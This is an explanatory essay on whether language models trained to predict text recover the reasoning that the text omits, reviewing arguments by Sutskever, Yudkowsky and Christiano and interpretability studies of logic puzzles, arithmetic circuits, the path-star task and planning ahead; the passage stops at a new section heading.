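# Do models trained to predict text recover the reasoning that the text leaves out? Conclusions, proof steps and expert moves

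## The claim that predicting a conclusion requires the reasoning behind it

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text, one small piece at a time. Much of that text states the result of someone's reasoning but omits the reasoning. A schoolbook problem may read: "Maria buys 4 notebooks at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. Her change is 8 dollars." The author multiplied and subtracted but printed only the answer. A textbook proof may go in one line from "n is odd" to "so n² − 1 is divisible by 8", leaving the reader to write n as 2k + 1, factor n² − 1 into 4k(k + 1), and notice that either k or k + 1 is even. The record of a chess game may list a grandmaster's move as "Rxd7" (rook takes on d7) without the alternatives the player considered and rejected.

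Unstated reasoning means the steps an author went through, or could give on request, that do not appear in the text before the conclusion. A model that predicts the 8, the divisor or the rook move has matched the conclusion. That does not settle whether anything like the missing steps took place inside the model, which is contested.

### What training measures

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one run through its layers, called a forward pass, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm) and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. *How Models Are Made*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes the next stage as repeated blame assignment,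 in which an algorithm computes each weight's share of the error, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this for trillions of tokens.

The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the right token, not on how the network arrived at that probability.

A forward pass also has a fixed number of layers, 96 in the slides' example, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive operations, however hard the next token is to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that training shapes the computation at earlier tokens to be useful for later ones, so work on Maria's change can begin before the sentence reaches the word "change". But no chain of operations within the network can be longer than the stack of layers. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, avoids this limit because each written token becomes input to the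 next forward pass. When the text goes straight to the 8, there are no written steps to use, so any multiplication and subtraction must happen as unwritten reasoning inside the network.

Today's assistants go through further training after the text-prediction stage, as The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* points out. The dispute below is about what the prediction stage requires.

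### The detective's last page

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known illustration of the claim in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (27 October 2022). A system has read a mystery novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit, and must predict that name. A very good predictor would narrow the choice to two or three people, and Sutskever held that nobody can do that "without really going deep into the meaning of the novel".

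Working out the culprit does lower the loss. A predictor that cannot tell which of six suspects is guilty gives each a probability of one sixth, for a loss of 1.79 nats. The loss falls to 0.69 if it can eliminate four of them, and to 0.05 if it is 95% sure of the right one. But this gain is on one word in a whole book, and Sutskever himself called the argument intuitive.

Sutskever used the detective story again in March 2023, the day after the release of GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. In the transcript, which Thompson (2023) published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, he calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network that predicts text better has a more accurate picture of whatever produced it. Huang concluded that naming the murderer takes a fair amount of reasoning. Sutskever was more guarded. He replied that reasoning is not a well-defined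 concept, that asking a network to think out loud had proved very effective, and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go. Around the same time, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that models were bad at multistep reasoning when they could not write out the steps, and quite good at it when they could. So he did not think that the models of his day could reliably name the murderer without writing out their reasoning.

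### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, took the argument further in April 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He said that predicting a text is a different task from writing it, and often a harder one. He used this to dispute the common belief that a model trained on human writing can become at most as capable as the people who wrote it. For example, somebody who posts a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, can make each entry by multiplying two primes. A model that reads the list from left to right sees each product first and would have to factor it to predict what comes next. Scientists write a results section after seeing the results, but the model has to guess them. An author may spend days on a passage, while the model gets one forward pass to predict each token. Predicting exactly which mistake a given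 person will make also takes a great deal of skill, even though making the mistake takes none.

On this view the training task calls for a model of "the thoughts in your mind whose shadow is your text output".

Researchers have since turned the same intuition into a statistical model. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats human writing on the web as a compressed record of a thought process, with the thoughts as a hidden variable. Write c for the text so far, x for the next token and z for a possible line of thought behind it. Then probability theory gives

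P(x | c) = Σ_z P(z | c) · P(x | z, c)

The probability of the next token is a sum over every line of thought the author might have followed. Each term is the probability of that line of thought given the text so far, multiplied by the probability of the next token if the author followed it. One line of thought dominates the sum for Maria's change and leads to 8, while the rook move may have several, some of which lead to other moves.

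The formula shows why unstated reasoning matters to a predictor, but it doesn't show that the predictor has to recover that reasoning. The loss depends only on the left-hand side, and a network can get that number right by working through something like the right-hand side or by any other method that gives the same number.

Yudkowsky wrote that predicting text is a different and harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if the networks ended up thinking the way humans do. His argument requires only some computation good enough to anticipate the conclusion, and that computation could differ from the steps the text's author took.

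### Replies: what a task demands and what training delivers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment that a language model is best thought of as a predictor. He then asked whether the model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *via* predicting what a person would say, which the loss function doesn't determine. He suggested comparing a model's direct forecast of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of what a person would say while thinking through the outcome step by step. To the extent that the second forecast is smarter, much of the model's ability comes from steps that people wrote down and the model learned to copy. Christiano expected each approach to do better in some respects. Direct prediction can draw on a tacit knowledge of news stories that no human has, but he thought copied steps looked more useful for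 most economically relevant work.

If the second possibility is the main one, a model could learn to reason well in writing from texts that show their working, but still fail to recover the missing reasoning when a text skips from question to answer.

Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of the task means much while models are still far from performing it perfectly. One commenter compared the task to rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, which is very hard, but a player can win a third of the rounds by guessing, without making any progress on the cipher.

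Jan Kulveit, another researcher, accepted that prediction has no ceiling at human level but objected to the reasoning. Brains also predict their inputs, he argued, and with unlimited resources that task is as general as predicting the internet. People and language models differ in what they predict, how they are built and how they are bounded. A bounded predictor has to use its limited computation where it reduces error the most. Emulating the process behind a person's systematic errors is often the way to predict them with the least computation, but a sensible predictor uses none on random errors. What would minimize the loss function therefore reveals little about what a system will do, just as a person's wish to know the winning lottery numbers reveals little about their abilities.

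Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the idea of a human ceiling. A later reviewer of the post thought the title implied more than that, since it moves from "the training task is a prediction task", which the examples support, to "the trained model is a predictor", which they barely address. The reviewer has a point, because although the examples establish that better reasoning would lower the loss on some texts, they cannot establish that a particular network, with its depth and training data, has found that reasoning.

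*How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that predicting a good chess player's next move gives a model a direct incentive to consider the opponent's replies, but warns that a training goal does not guarantee a matching computation in the trained model. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned such a computation only partway through training. The network, a three-layer transformer (the standard architecture of language models), was trained to combine two premises while ignoring distracting ones. The task stayed the same throughout, but the network guessed at random among the candidates for a long stretch before its accuracy jumped abruptly to 100%.

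The gap also weakens the dismissal of models as "just next-token predictors". Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the training target does not describe the algorithm that training produces, just as evolution's "target" of reproduction does not describe what a person thinks while doing a sum. That seems right, and it means we can't tell from the training target whether a model reasons.

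### Three routes to a correct prediction

A model that gives a high probability to the 8, the divisor or the rook move may have derived it, meaning that the network computes intermediate results that support the answer, and the answer depends on them. For Maria's change, the network would represent 12, the price of the notebooks, and a later stage would subtract it from 20. These steps may differ from the author's.

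A model that predicts a conclusion may have a compiled skill rather than the reasoning behind the conclusion. A compiled skill is a direct link from situation to response, built by practice that once involved explicit steps. A mathematician who has seen n² − 1 for odd n a hundred times writes "divisible by 8" without factoring, and strong chess players often see a move before they calculate it. A model could learn such links from the experts' output without doing the practice that built them.

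A model may instead rely on an answer-level heuristic, a rule that makes the right answer likely based on surface cues or words that tend to occur together. For Maria's change, such a rule might favour 8 only because small whole numbers often follow the words "her change is". *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that answer questions chaining two facts by using a direct association between the subject of the question and the final answer, skipping the intermediate step that connects them.

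A compiled skill is hard to distinguish from a heuristic because both are fast and neither has intermediate steps. But a compiled skill responds to the features that make the answer right, at least over the range of cases that the practice covered, while a heuristic responds to features that merely tend to accompany the answer.

On familiar examples all three can produce the same probabilities, and hence the same loss. They come apart under the following tests.

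| Route | New combination of familiar parts | Altered input | Altered intermediate result inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Correct until the steps outrun the network's depth | Answer moves to the new correct value | Answer moves to whatever the altered result implies |
| Compiled skill | Correct near the practised cases, unreliable beyond them | Correct for familiar kinds of change | Little effect |
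| Answer-level heuristic | Mostly wrong | Old answer persists while the cues persist | Little effect |

Testing models on unseen combinations is the oldest of the three ideas, and its results are the hardest to interpret. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.1, to construct finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. The models handled constraints on the position of symbols, which are common in teaching material, but failed when a problem combined these with restrictions on order. The paper attributes these results to retrieval of familiar patterns. That may be right, but a model that derives its answers can also fail when a problem gets longer, so failure alone does not show which method it used. Success on rules that the training data cannot have contained is more informative. *Beyond Memorization: Extending Reasoning Depth* (2025) trained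 networks from scratch on cellular automata (rows of cells that update by a local rule) and kept the training and test rules separate. Most of the networks could infer an unseen rule and predict the next state. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to apply the rule several times, as we would expect if they were deriving the answer with too few layers.

An easier test is to alter the input. If the minus sign in the proof becomes a plus, the expression is n² + 1, which for odd n is always divisible by 2 and never by 4. A model that still predicts "8" was following the wording. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on school mathematics, using three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers took problems that a model had solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing any reasoning,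 and changed one number in each to change the answer. On the English problems, the models still gave the old answer in 27 to 32% of cases without written reasoning, and in 16 to 25% with it. About a tenth of the edits had accidentally left the answer unchanged, so the true share of recalled answers is lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely recompute. Their measure supports a weaker conclusion, because it counts how often the models gave the old answer, not how often they got the new one right, so a model that was merely confused by the edit would also score well.

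They also reworded the problems without changing the mathematics. Accuracy without written steps on the reworded problems was 70 to 86% in English, which is hard to explain by plain recall of the original wording. Some of the drop from 100% must be due to chance, because a single lucky attempt in ten was enough to include a problem in the test.

The most direct evidence comes from changing a model's internal states and observing the effect on its answer. In *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The sentence never names Texas, the bridge between the two facts, but a tool for reading internal states found "Texas" at the word "Dallas". Swapping in the internal direction for California at that point changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, which a bare association between Dallas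 and Austin would not explain. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) repeated the exercise on 100 such questions, half with a state as the bridge and half with a country, and an automated search found the intermediate step in 97. Suppressing that step made the correct answer less probable and amplifying it made the correct answer more probable, including on questions the model had at first got wrong. These questions require only short chains of very well-known facts, the conditions most favorable to derivation.

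A network can also combine recall with computation. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small language models on four-digit addition and on two-step questions about relations, with some wrong answers planted in the training data. The models memorised the wrong answers but kept the general mechanism that solves new cases. Even when producing a memorised wrong answer, they used that mechanism to work out intermediate results, then overrode them. A network that recalls an answer may therefore also have computed the right one.

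## How a predictor can score well without the reasoning

### What a derivation saves

Suppose that on some token a heuristic gives the right answer a probability of 0.25, and a derivation would give it 0.95. The derivation would lower the loss on that token from 1.39 nats to 0.05, a reduction of about 1.34. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, however, and if one token in 10,000 is of this kind, the average falls by only about 0.00013 nats. A network could get the same reduction by raising the probability it gives the correct token at every position by 0.013%, for example from 0.5 to 0.50007.

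The heuristic also accounts for most of the reduction in loss. If the network started by giving the right answer a probability of 0.01, using the heuristic to raise that to 0.25 reduces the loss by 3.22 nats, and using the derivation to raise it further to 0.95 reduces the loss by only another 1.34 nats.

Heuristics are also easier to learn. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each in whatever direction lowers the loss at that moment. A link from "her change is" to small whole numbers lowers the loss as soon as it begins to form. Deriving Maria's 8 dollars requires several parts of the network to work together, and the multiplication barely lowers the loss until a later stage uses its result. So the network tends to learn a partial heuristic first. The small network of Guo and colleagues followed this pattern, guessing among the candidates for a long time before its accuracy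 jumped.

Training still favors deriving the answer after the model has learned the heuristic. Each training example pushes up the right token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, so the push is 0.75 with the heuristic, compared with 0.99 at the start. Ten trillion tokens of training text would contain a billion tokens of this kind, and a network with enough capacity might well learn the derivation eventually.

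It takes experiments to find out whether real networks score well without the reasoning. Logic and arithmetic are good test cases because the correct steps are not in dispute. It is harder to tell with factual questions, where a network may go straight from the subject to the answer, or with chess, where it may just be choosing safe moves.

### Cues that fail when the problems change

A clear case of a shortcut passing for reasoning predates today's large models. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early transformer from Google, on small logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts ("Alice is smart", "Alice is cautious"), rules ("if smart and cautious, sad") and a query ("Alice is sad"), and the network has to answer true or false. The adjectives are interchangeable labels, so knowing their meanings doesn't help. The hardest puzzles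 require six successive steps of applying rules.

The researchers first showed that BERT can represent the real procedure. They set its weights by hand so that each layer applied the rules once, and this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. Then they trained ordinary copies on hundreds of thousands of examples, generated in two ways. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The answers-first method decides at random which statements are true, then draws facts and rules that fit. Both methods use the same logic and can produce any puzzle in the set, so a network that had learned the logic should do equally well on examples from either.

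| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Accuracy at 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 66.9% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Training on a mixture of both didn't solve the problem. Accuracy was 95.6% on the mixture at six steps but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the answers-first puzzles.

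The network used the number of rules as one of its cues. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules tend to have the answer "true". The answer was "true" in 49.9% of rules-first puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training data to remove most of this cue, accuracy on six-step answers-first puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

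Such cues become very strong in combination. If a rules-first puzzle has 15 facts, the answer is "true" 90.8% of the time. If it also has 58 rules and the average length of its facts and rules lies in a certain narrow band, this rises to 99.1%. On puzzles that meet all three conditions, a predictor that used only these cues would have an average loss of about 0.05 nats, the same as the derivation in the calculation above, so learning logic would reduce its loss by almost nothing.

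Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. Their results look more mixed to me than that summary suggests.

The network trained on rules-first puzzles still scored 96% on three-step puzzles of the other type, where the cues differ somewhat, so it may have learned to chain a few rules and used cues for the rest. There is no similar evidence for the network trained on answers-first puzzles, which failed on the other type after a single step.

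In multiplication, a network can get part of an answer right with very little computation. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million products of numbers with up to four digits. It was nearly perfect on unseen products of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. They continued one run for 60 passes through the data in case the general method emerged late, but it did not. A fixed number of layers could explain why a model can't answer longer multiplications directly. It is a less convincing explanation for why GPT-3 also failed on larger problems after training on examples with all the working written out.

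Even the wrong answers often contained correct digits. To predict which ones, Dziri and colleagues measured how much some of the input digits reveal about a digit of the answer:

Relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known. The measure is 1 if X determines the digit and 0 if X gives no information about it. The last digits of two factors determine the last digit of their product. In 347 × 869, 7 times 9 is 63, so the product ends in 3. The leading digits of the factors narrow down the first digit of the product, because a number in the 300s times a number in the 800s lies between 240,000 and 360,000 and must start with 2 or 3. The middle digits of the answer, 301,543, depend on nearly all the input digits. Guessing evenly among ten digits gives a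 loss of 2.30 nats per digit, or 13.8 for all six. The two shortcuts reduce that total by 3.9 nats without anything close to a full multiplication.

The models learned these patterns. The shortcut for the first digit gives only an estimate, while the rule for the last digit is exact and is also a step in schoolbook multiplication.

### Addition from partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of models that had learned arithmetic only from ordinary text. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta that represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to complete "226 – 68 =" in one forward pass. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal state with the corresponding parts from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer shifted. In the later layers,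 about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for most of the model's arithmetic performance. A neuron is a unit that becomes active for certain inputs and raises the scores of certain output tokens.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Several such rules apply to 226 – 68, and each adds a little to the score of 158, which ends up with the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule, but they counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60%, and they acknowledge that the types were ones a human would think of.

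Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Many answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much further, and by much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons did.

The researchers also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, a model with public checkpoints. The earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, 23,000 steps into a run of 143,000, already depended on them, which fits the idea that partial heuristics come first. But no other method replaced them later. The network kept adding similar rules, and its arithmetic still depended on them at the end of training.

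On average, more neurons matched the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than the ones it got right, so its errors did not come from a lack of rules. But the neurons that matched the failed problems gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the total at about 92. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so combining the paths gives the exact sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

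A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found an organized version of the same idea in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Nikankin's model. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. The researchers had expected it to do arithmetic on a cycle of twelve. Only 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer, take part in the addition, and the model uses the same ones for ordinary sums, days and months.

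Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains how the addition works. The model represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on, each as a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock. To add 6 and 8, separate groups of neurons work out that the sum leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. The circle for division by 100 gives the number's approximate size, but 17 sits very close to 16 and 18 on it, so the smaller circles help to tell them apart. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model combines approximate size with exact remainders to identify one number.

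When the researchers changed the sum on these circles, the model's answer changed to the corresponding month. They had to magnify the signal to many times its natural strength to get this effect, and they describe their account as incomplete. The result is still evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate sum that does not appear in the text. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training of the same model sharpens these base-10 representations.

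### When partial rules amount to a method

A neuron that tracks whether a number is even would be a heuristic in Nikankin's terms and a component of an addition method in Feucht's. The two groups may not have studied the same neurons, but the overlap shows that heuristics and algorithms are not always distinct, because enough partial rules together can compute the right function.

It matters whether the rules together determine the answer. For example, an estimate within 5 and the correct last digit determine a sum. The counts that BERT relied on don't determine whether a statement is provable, because two puzzles can have the same counts but different answers.

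It also matters whether a pattern holds regardless of how the examples were generated. The last digit of a sum always follows from the last digits of the numbers added, but the share of "true" answers among puzzles with 80 rules depends on how the puzzles were generated. Zhang's test is therefore more informative than a test on longer problems, because it changed how the puzzles were sampled but kept the same range of difficulty. A network with a sound method can fail on longer problems because it has too few layers.

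A fair standard for calling a procedure an algorithm is that its rules determine the answer throughout some range and keep working when the examples change. Some people would also require it to work on numbers of any length, as schoolbook addition does, but no single forward pass could do that. The addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B comes close to the fairer standard, and its reuse for months and days supports calling it an algorithm. Nikankin's results are harder to classify. Rules about size and remainders are appropriate for subtraction, but some of them fail to respond to cases they should cover, so together they are more an unreliable method than a set of misleading cues.

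A model can reach the right conclusion by a sound method that differs from the author's. Someone who writes that an appointment six months after August falls in February probably counted through the months or pictured a calendar. Llama-3.1-8B finds the month by adding remainders, so it derives the conclusion without recovering the author's unstated reasoning.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the average losses of its models since GPT-3.5. The figures are for the models before they were trained to be assistants. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed average loss as a common measure for AI developers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that it measures how well a model predicts the next token, not how well it solves tasks.

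The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The mathematical results count against Dziri and colleagues' broader suggestion that transformers may be inherently limited on problems with many dependent steps. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

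A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is large, but many changes could produce it. The probability of every token could have risen by 16%. Or 11% of the tokens could have gone from 0.25 to 0.95 while the rest stayed the same. Some tokens could also have become less likely, as long as gains on others outweighed them. If one token in 10,000 needs a derivation, a complete switch from heuristics to derivations would account for less than a thousandth of the fall. Code may well have far more such tokens than ordinary prose, but even at one in 100 they would account for only about 9%. The loss can also fall without any change in the model's first choice, as when the probability of a token it already favored goes from 0.6 to 0.9.

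Models with lower average loss are generally more capable. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues this for earlier models, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that models with lower loss are also better at tasks they must do without writing out their reasoning. But this is a correlation across whole models, and better knowledge or heuristics could contribute to it as well as the ability to carry out longer derivations.

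Models can also improve without predicting text much better. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved mainly through later training and written reasoning. It also notes that the test set was small and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

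To find out where a model has improved, one needs the loss on individual tokens. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues tracked next-token predictions during the training of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. To study missing reasoning, one would also have to mark in advance the tokens that state a conclusion whose steps the text omits, then compare the model's gains on those tokens with its gains on the rest.

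## When the conclusion is written before its justification

Some texts give their reasoning only after the conclusion. A research abstract usually reports the finding before the paper explains how it was reached. A headline comes before its story, and a theorem before its proof. Answer keys often print "C" and then explain why, and many court judgments open with the outcome and then give the reasons.

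People can skip ahead or read the passage twice, but a language model predicts from left to right, so it has to assign a probability to the conclusion before any of the justification appears. For that prediction, the justification is as unavailable as if the text had left it out.

### What the order costs

A circular tram line has eight stations, numbered 0 to 7. A tram starts at station 0 and moves forward 5 stops, then 7, then 6, then 3. To find where it ends up, we can add one move at a time and subtract 8 whenever the total goes above 7. The first move takes the tram to station 5, the second to station 4 (12 − 8), the third to station 2 (10 − 8), and the last to station 5.

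A textbook could print the answer before the working or after it. By the rules of probability,

P(answer | question) · P(working | question, answer) = P(working | question) · P(answer | question, working)

Both sides of the equation equal the joint probability of the answer and the working. A predictor with unlimited computation therefore has the same total loss whether the answer comes before or after the working. Because the question determines the answer, such a predictor has zero loss on the answer in either position.

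Suppose a predictor can work out one move at a time but not four in a row. If the working comes first, each step is easy and the answer repeats the result of the last one. If the answer comes first, all eight stations look equally plausible, and the predictor has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, due entirely to the order. The moves add up to 21, an odd number, so the tram must stop at an odd station. A predictor that used this partial rule would have four candidates left and a loss of 1.39 nats.

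An answer that comes before its working has a high loss, so training on it produces large updates. But these updates carry little information, because they raise the probability of "5" without indicating that the tram passed through stations 4 and 2. When the working comes first, each of those stations is a separate prediction target, and the network can learn the moves one by one.

### The path-star task

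Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, isolated this difficulty in a small puzzle. They draw a graph with a central node and several arms, each arm a chain of nodes. The model reads a shuffled list of the links, followed by the central node and the far end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. Suppose that the center is 7 and that the arms are 7→31→4→62 and 7→88→15→50. The model might read:

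4→62, 7→88, 31→4, 15→50, 7→31, 88→15; start 7, goal 50

The right continuation is 7, 88, 15, 50.

The hard part is choosing the first step out of the center, to 31 or to 88, because the labels are random and neither number looks more likely. Working backward from the goal is easy, since the only link into 50 comes from 15, and the only link into 15 comes from 88, which is linked to the center. So the first step is a kind of conclusion, and the nodes that justify it come later in the text.

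In training, the model is always given the true earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones, a practice called teacher forcing. When the model has to predict 15, the text already contains 88, so it can find the one link that starts at 88 and copy the node at the other end without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

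A network learns such a lookup quickly, and then the later nodes add almost nothing to the loss. Until then, each of those nodes could have helped the network learn one link of the backward route. Afterward, the network can learn the route only from predicting the first step. A chain of lookups with one mistake ends at an unrelated node, so a network that gets three of four lookups right predicts that step no better than one that gets none right. If each lookup had to be chosen from ten possible operations, a chain of four would have 10,000 combinations, and only one would lower the loss.

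The experiments matched this prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs until the models reproduced every training answer. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing among the arms would, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. Some runs went through the data 500 times, in case the models learned the method late. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exceptions were graphs with many arms, which were hard to train on at all.

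Reversing the answer removed most of the difficulty, because each step in writing 50, 15, 88, 7 is a single lookup. Even the models trained from scratch learned the reversed task.

Another of their experiments suggests that one forward pass is enough to trace an arm inside the network, at least on small graphs. The researchers replaced the earlier answer tokens with a blank symbol, so that the models could no longer copy from the printed path. In most settings the models then failed to fit even the training data. But on some of the easier graphs they learned to produce the whole path, including the first step, and they learned the nodes nearest the goal first. So those networks had enough layers for the computation, but they had not learned it in ordinary training.

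*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the blank-symbol method did not work consistently, though it still counts the result as evidence against teacher forcing. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the original failure. Accuracy was again at chance, and the first node was especially hard to learn. Neither result shows how often training on ordinary prose causes the same failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that this is unclear, and they did not test very large models. They also expect that a model could avoid the failure if its earlier training had included path-finding with the steps shown.

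They offer an untested conjecture about fiction. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him and, chapters later, turns out to be a double agent. A model can predict the revelation from the betrayal, which is already in the text. It may never learn that the author planned the betrayal with the revelation in mind. If so, its own stories would have arbitrary twists with contrived explanations.

The tram puzzle has the same problem on a smaller scale. When the answer comes first, the working still ends in "station 5", and a model can copy that 5 from the top of the solution without computing the last move.

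### Planning in worked solutions

In other tasks, ordinary next-token training does produce something like the backward search. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on invented school math problems. A problem might describe how many backpacks of each kind are in each classroom of several schools, with the sentences in random order and many of the quantities irrelevant to the question. Each solution calculates only the quantities needed for the answer, one per sentence. The network solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on. It also did well on problems with up to 32 operations, though the training problems had at most 21.

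To write the first sentence of a solution, the network has to pick a quantity that the answer depends on. Ye and colleagues tested whether the network has this information before it starts writing, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal state. At the end of the question, a probe predicted whether a quantity was needed with 99.6% accuracy on problems with 21 operations and 95.5% on problems with 32. Probes on an untrained network did much worse, so the information came from training.

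A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so it helps to check the probe against the network's mistakes. When the researchers replaced the question with another about the same quantities, the network sometimes computed a quantity it didn't need. In most of those cases, the probe had already marked that quantity as needed before the network began writing the solution.

This network most likely learned to look ahead, when the path-star models did not, because the true earlier sentences do not reveal the next one. In a path-star answer, each node after the first follows from the node before it. In these solutions, the network has to choose again at every sentence while irrelevant quantities remain available, so every sentence trains it to distinguish relevant quantities from irrelevant ones. The training set also contained more short problems than long ones, and short problems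 require looking back only a short way. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that their own task becomes easy when the arms are very short. Nobody has tested this comparison directly.

The network still wrote out its arithmetic. What it prepared in advance was the choice of steps, which is less than the final number.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that looking ahead depends on the task. In path-finding problems, the network's computation on the prompt contained a lot of information about tokens far into the answer, but in strings generated by a formal grammar, that information decreased steadily with distance.

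In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much such preparation helps on ordinary text. They compared ordinary training with a "myopic" version, which stops later losses from influencing earlier computation. A myopic model can still use its earlier states, but those states contain only information that helped with the token being predicted at the time. Wu and colleagues call this information breadcrumbs, and they call preparation for later tokens pre-caching.

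They first built an artificial task that two layers can solve well only by preparing in advance. The ordinary models solved it almost perfectly, while the myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. On web text the difference was much smaller:

| GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

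Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 nats, and breadcrumbs alone provide 1.93 of that. The remaining 0.12 is not trivial, since it raises the probability of the right token by about 13%, but it is an average over all text and doesn't show what the preparation consists of. The gap grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so larger models may do considerably more of the work on a question before they reach the answer.

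### Rhymes chosen before the line

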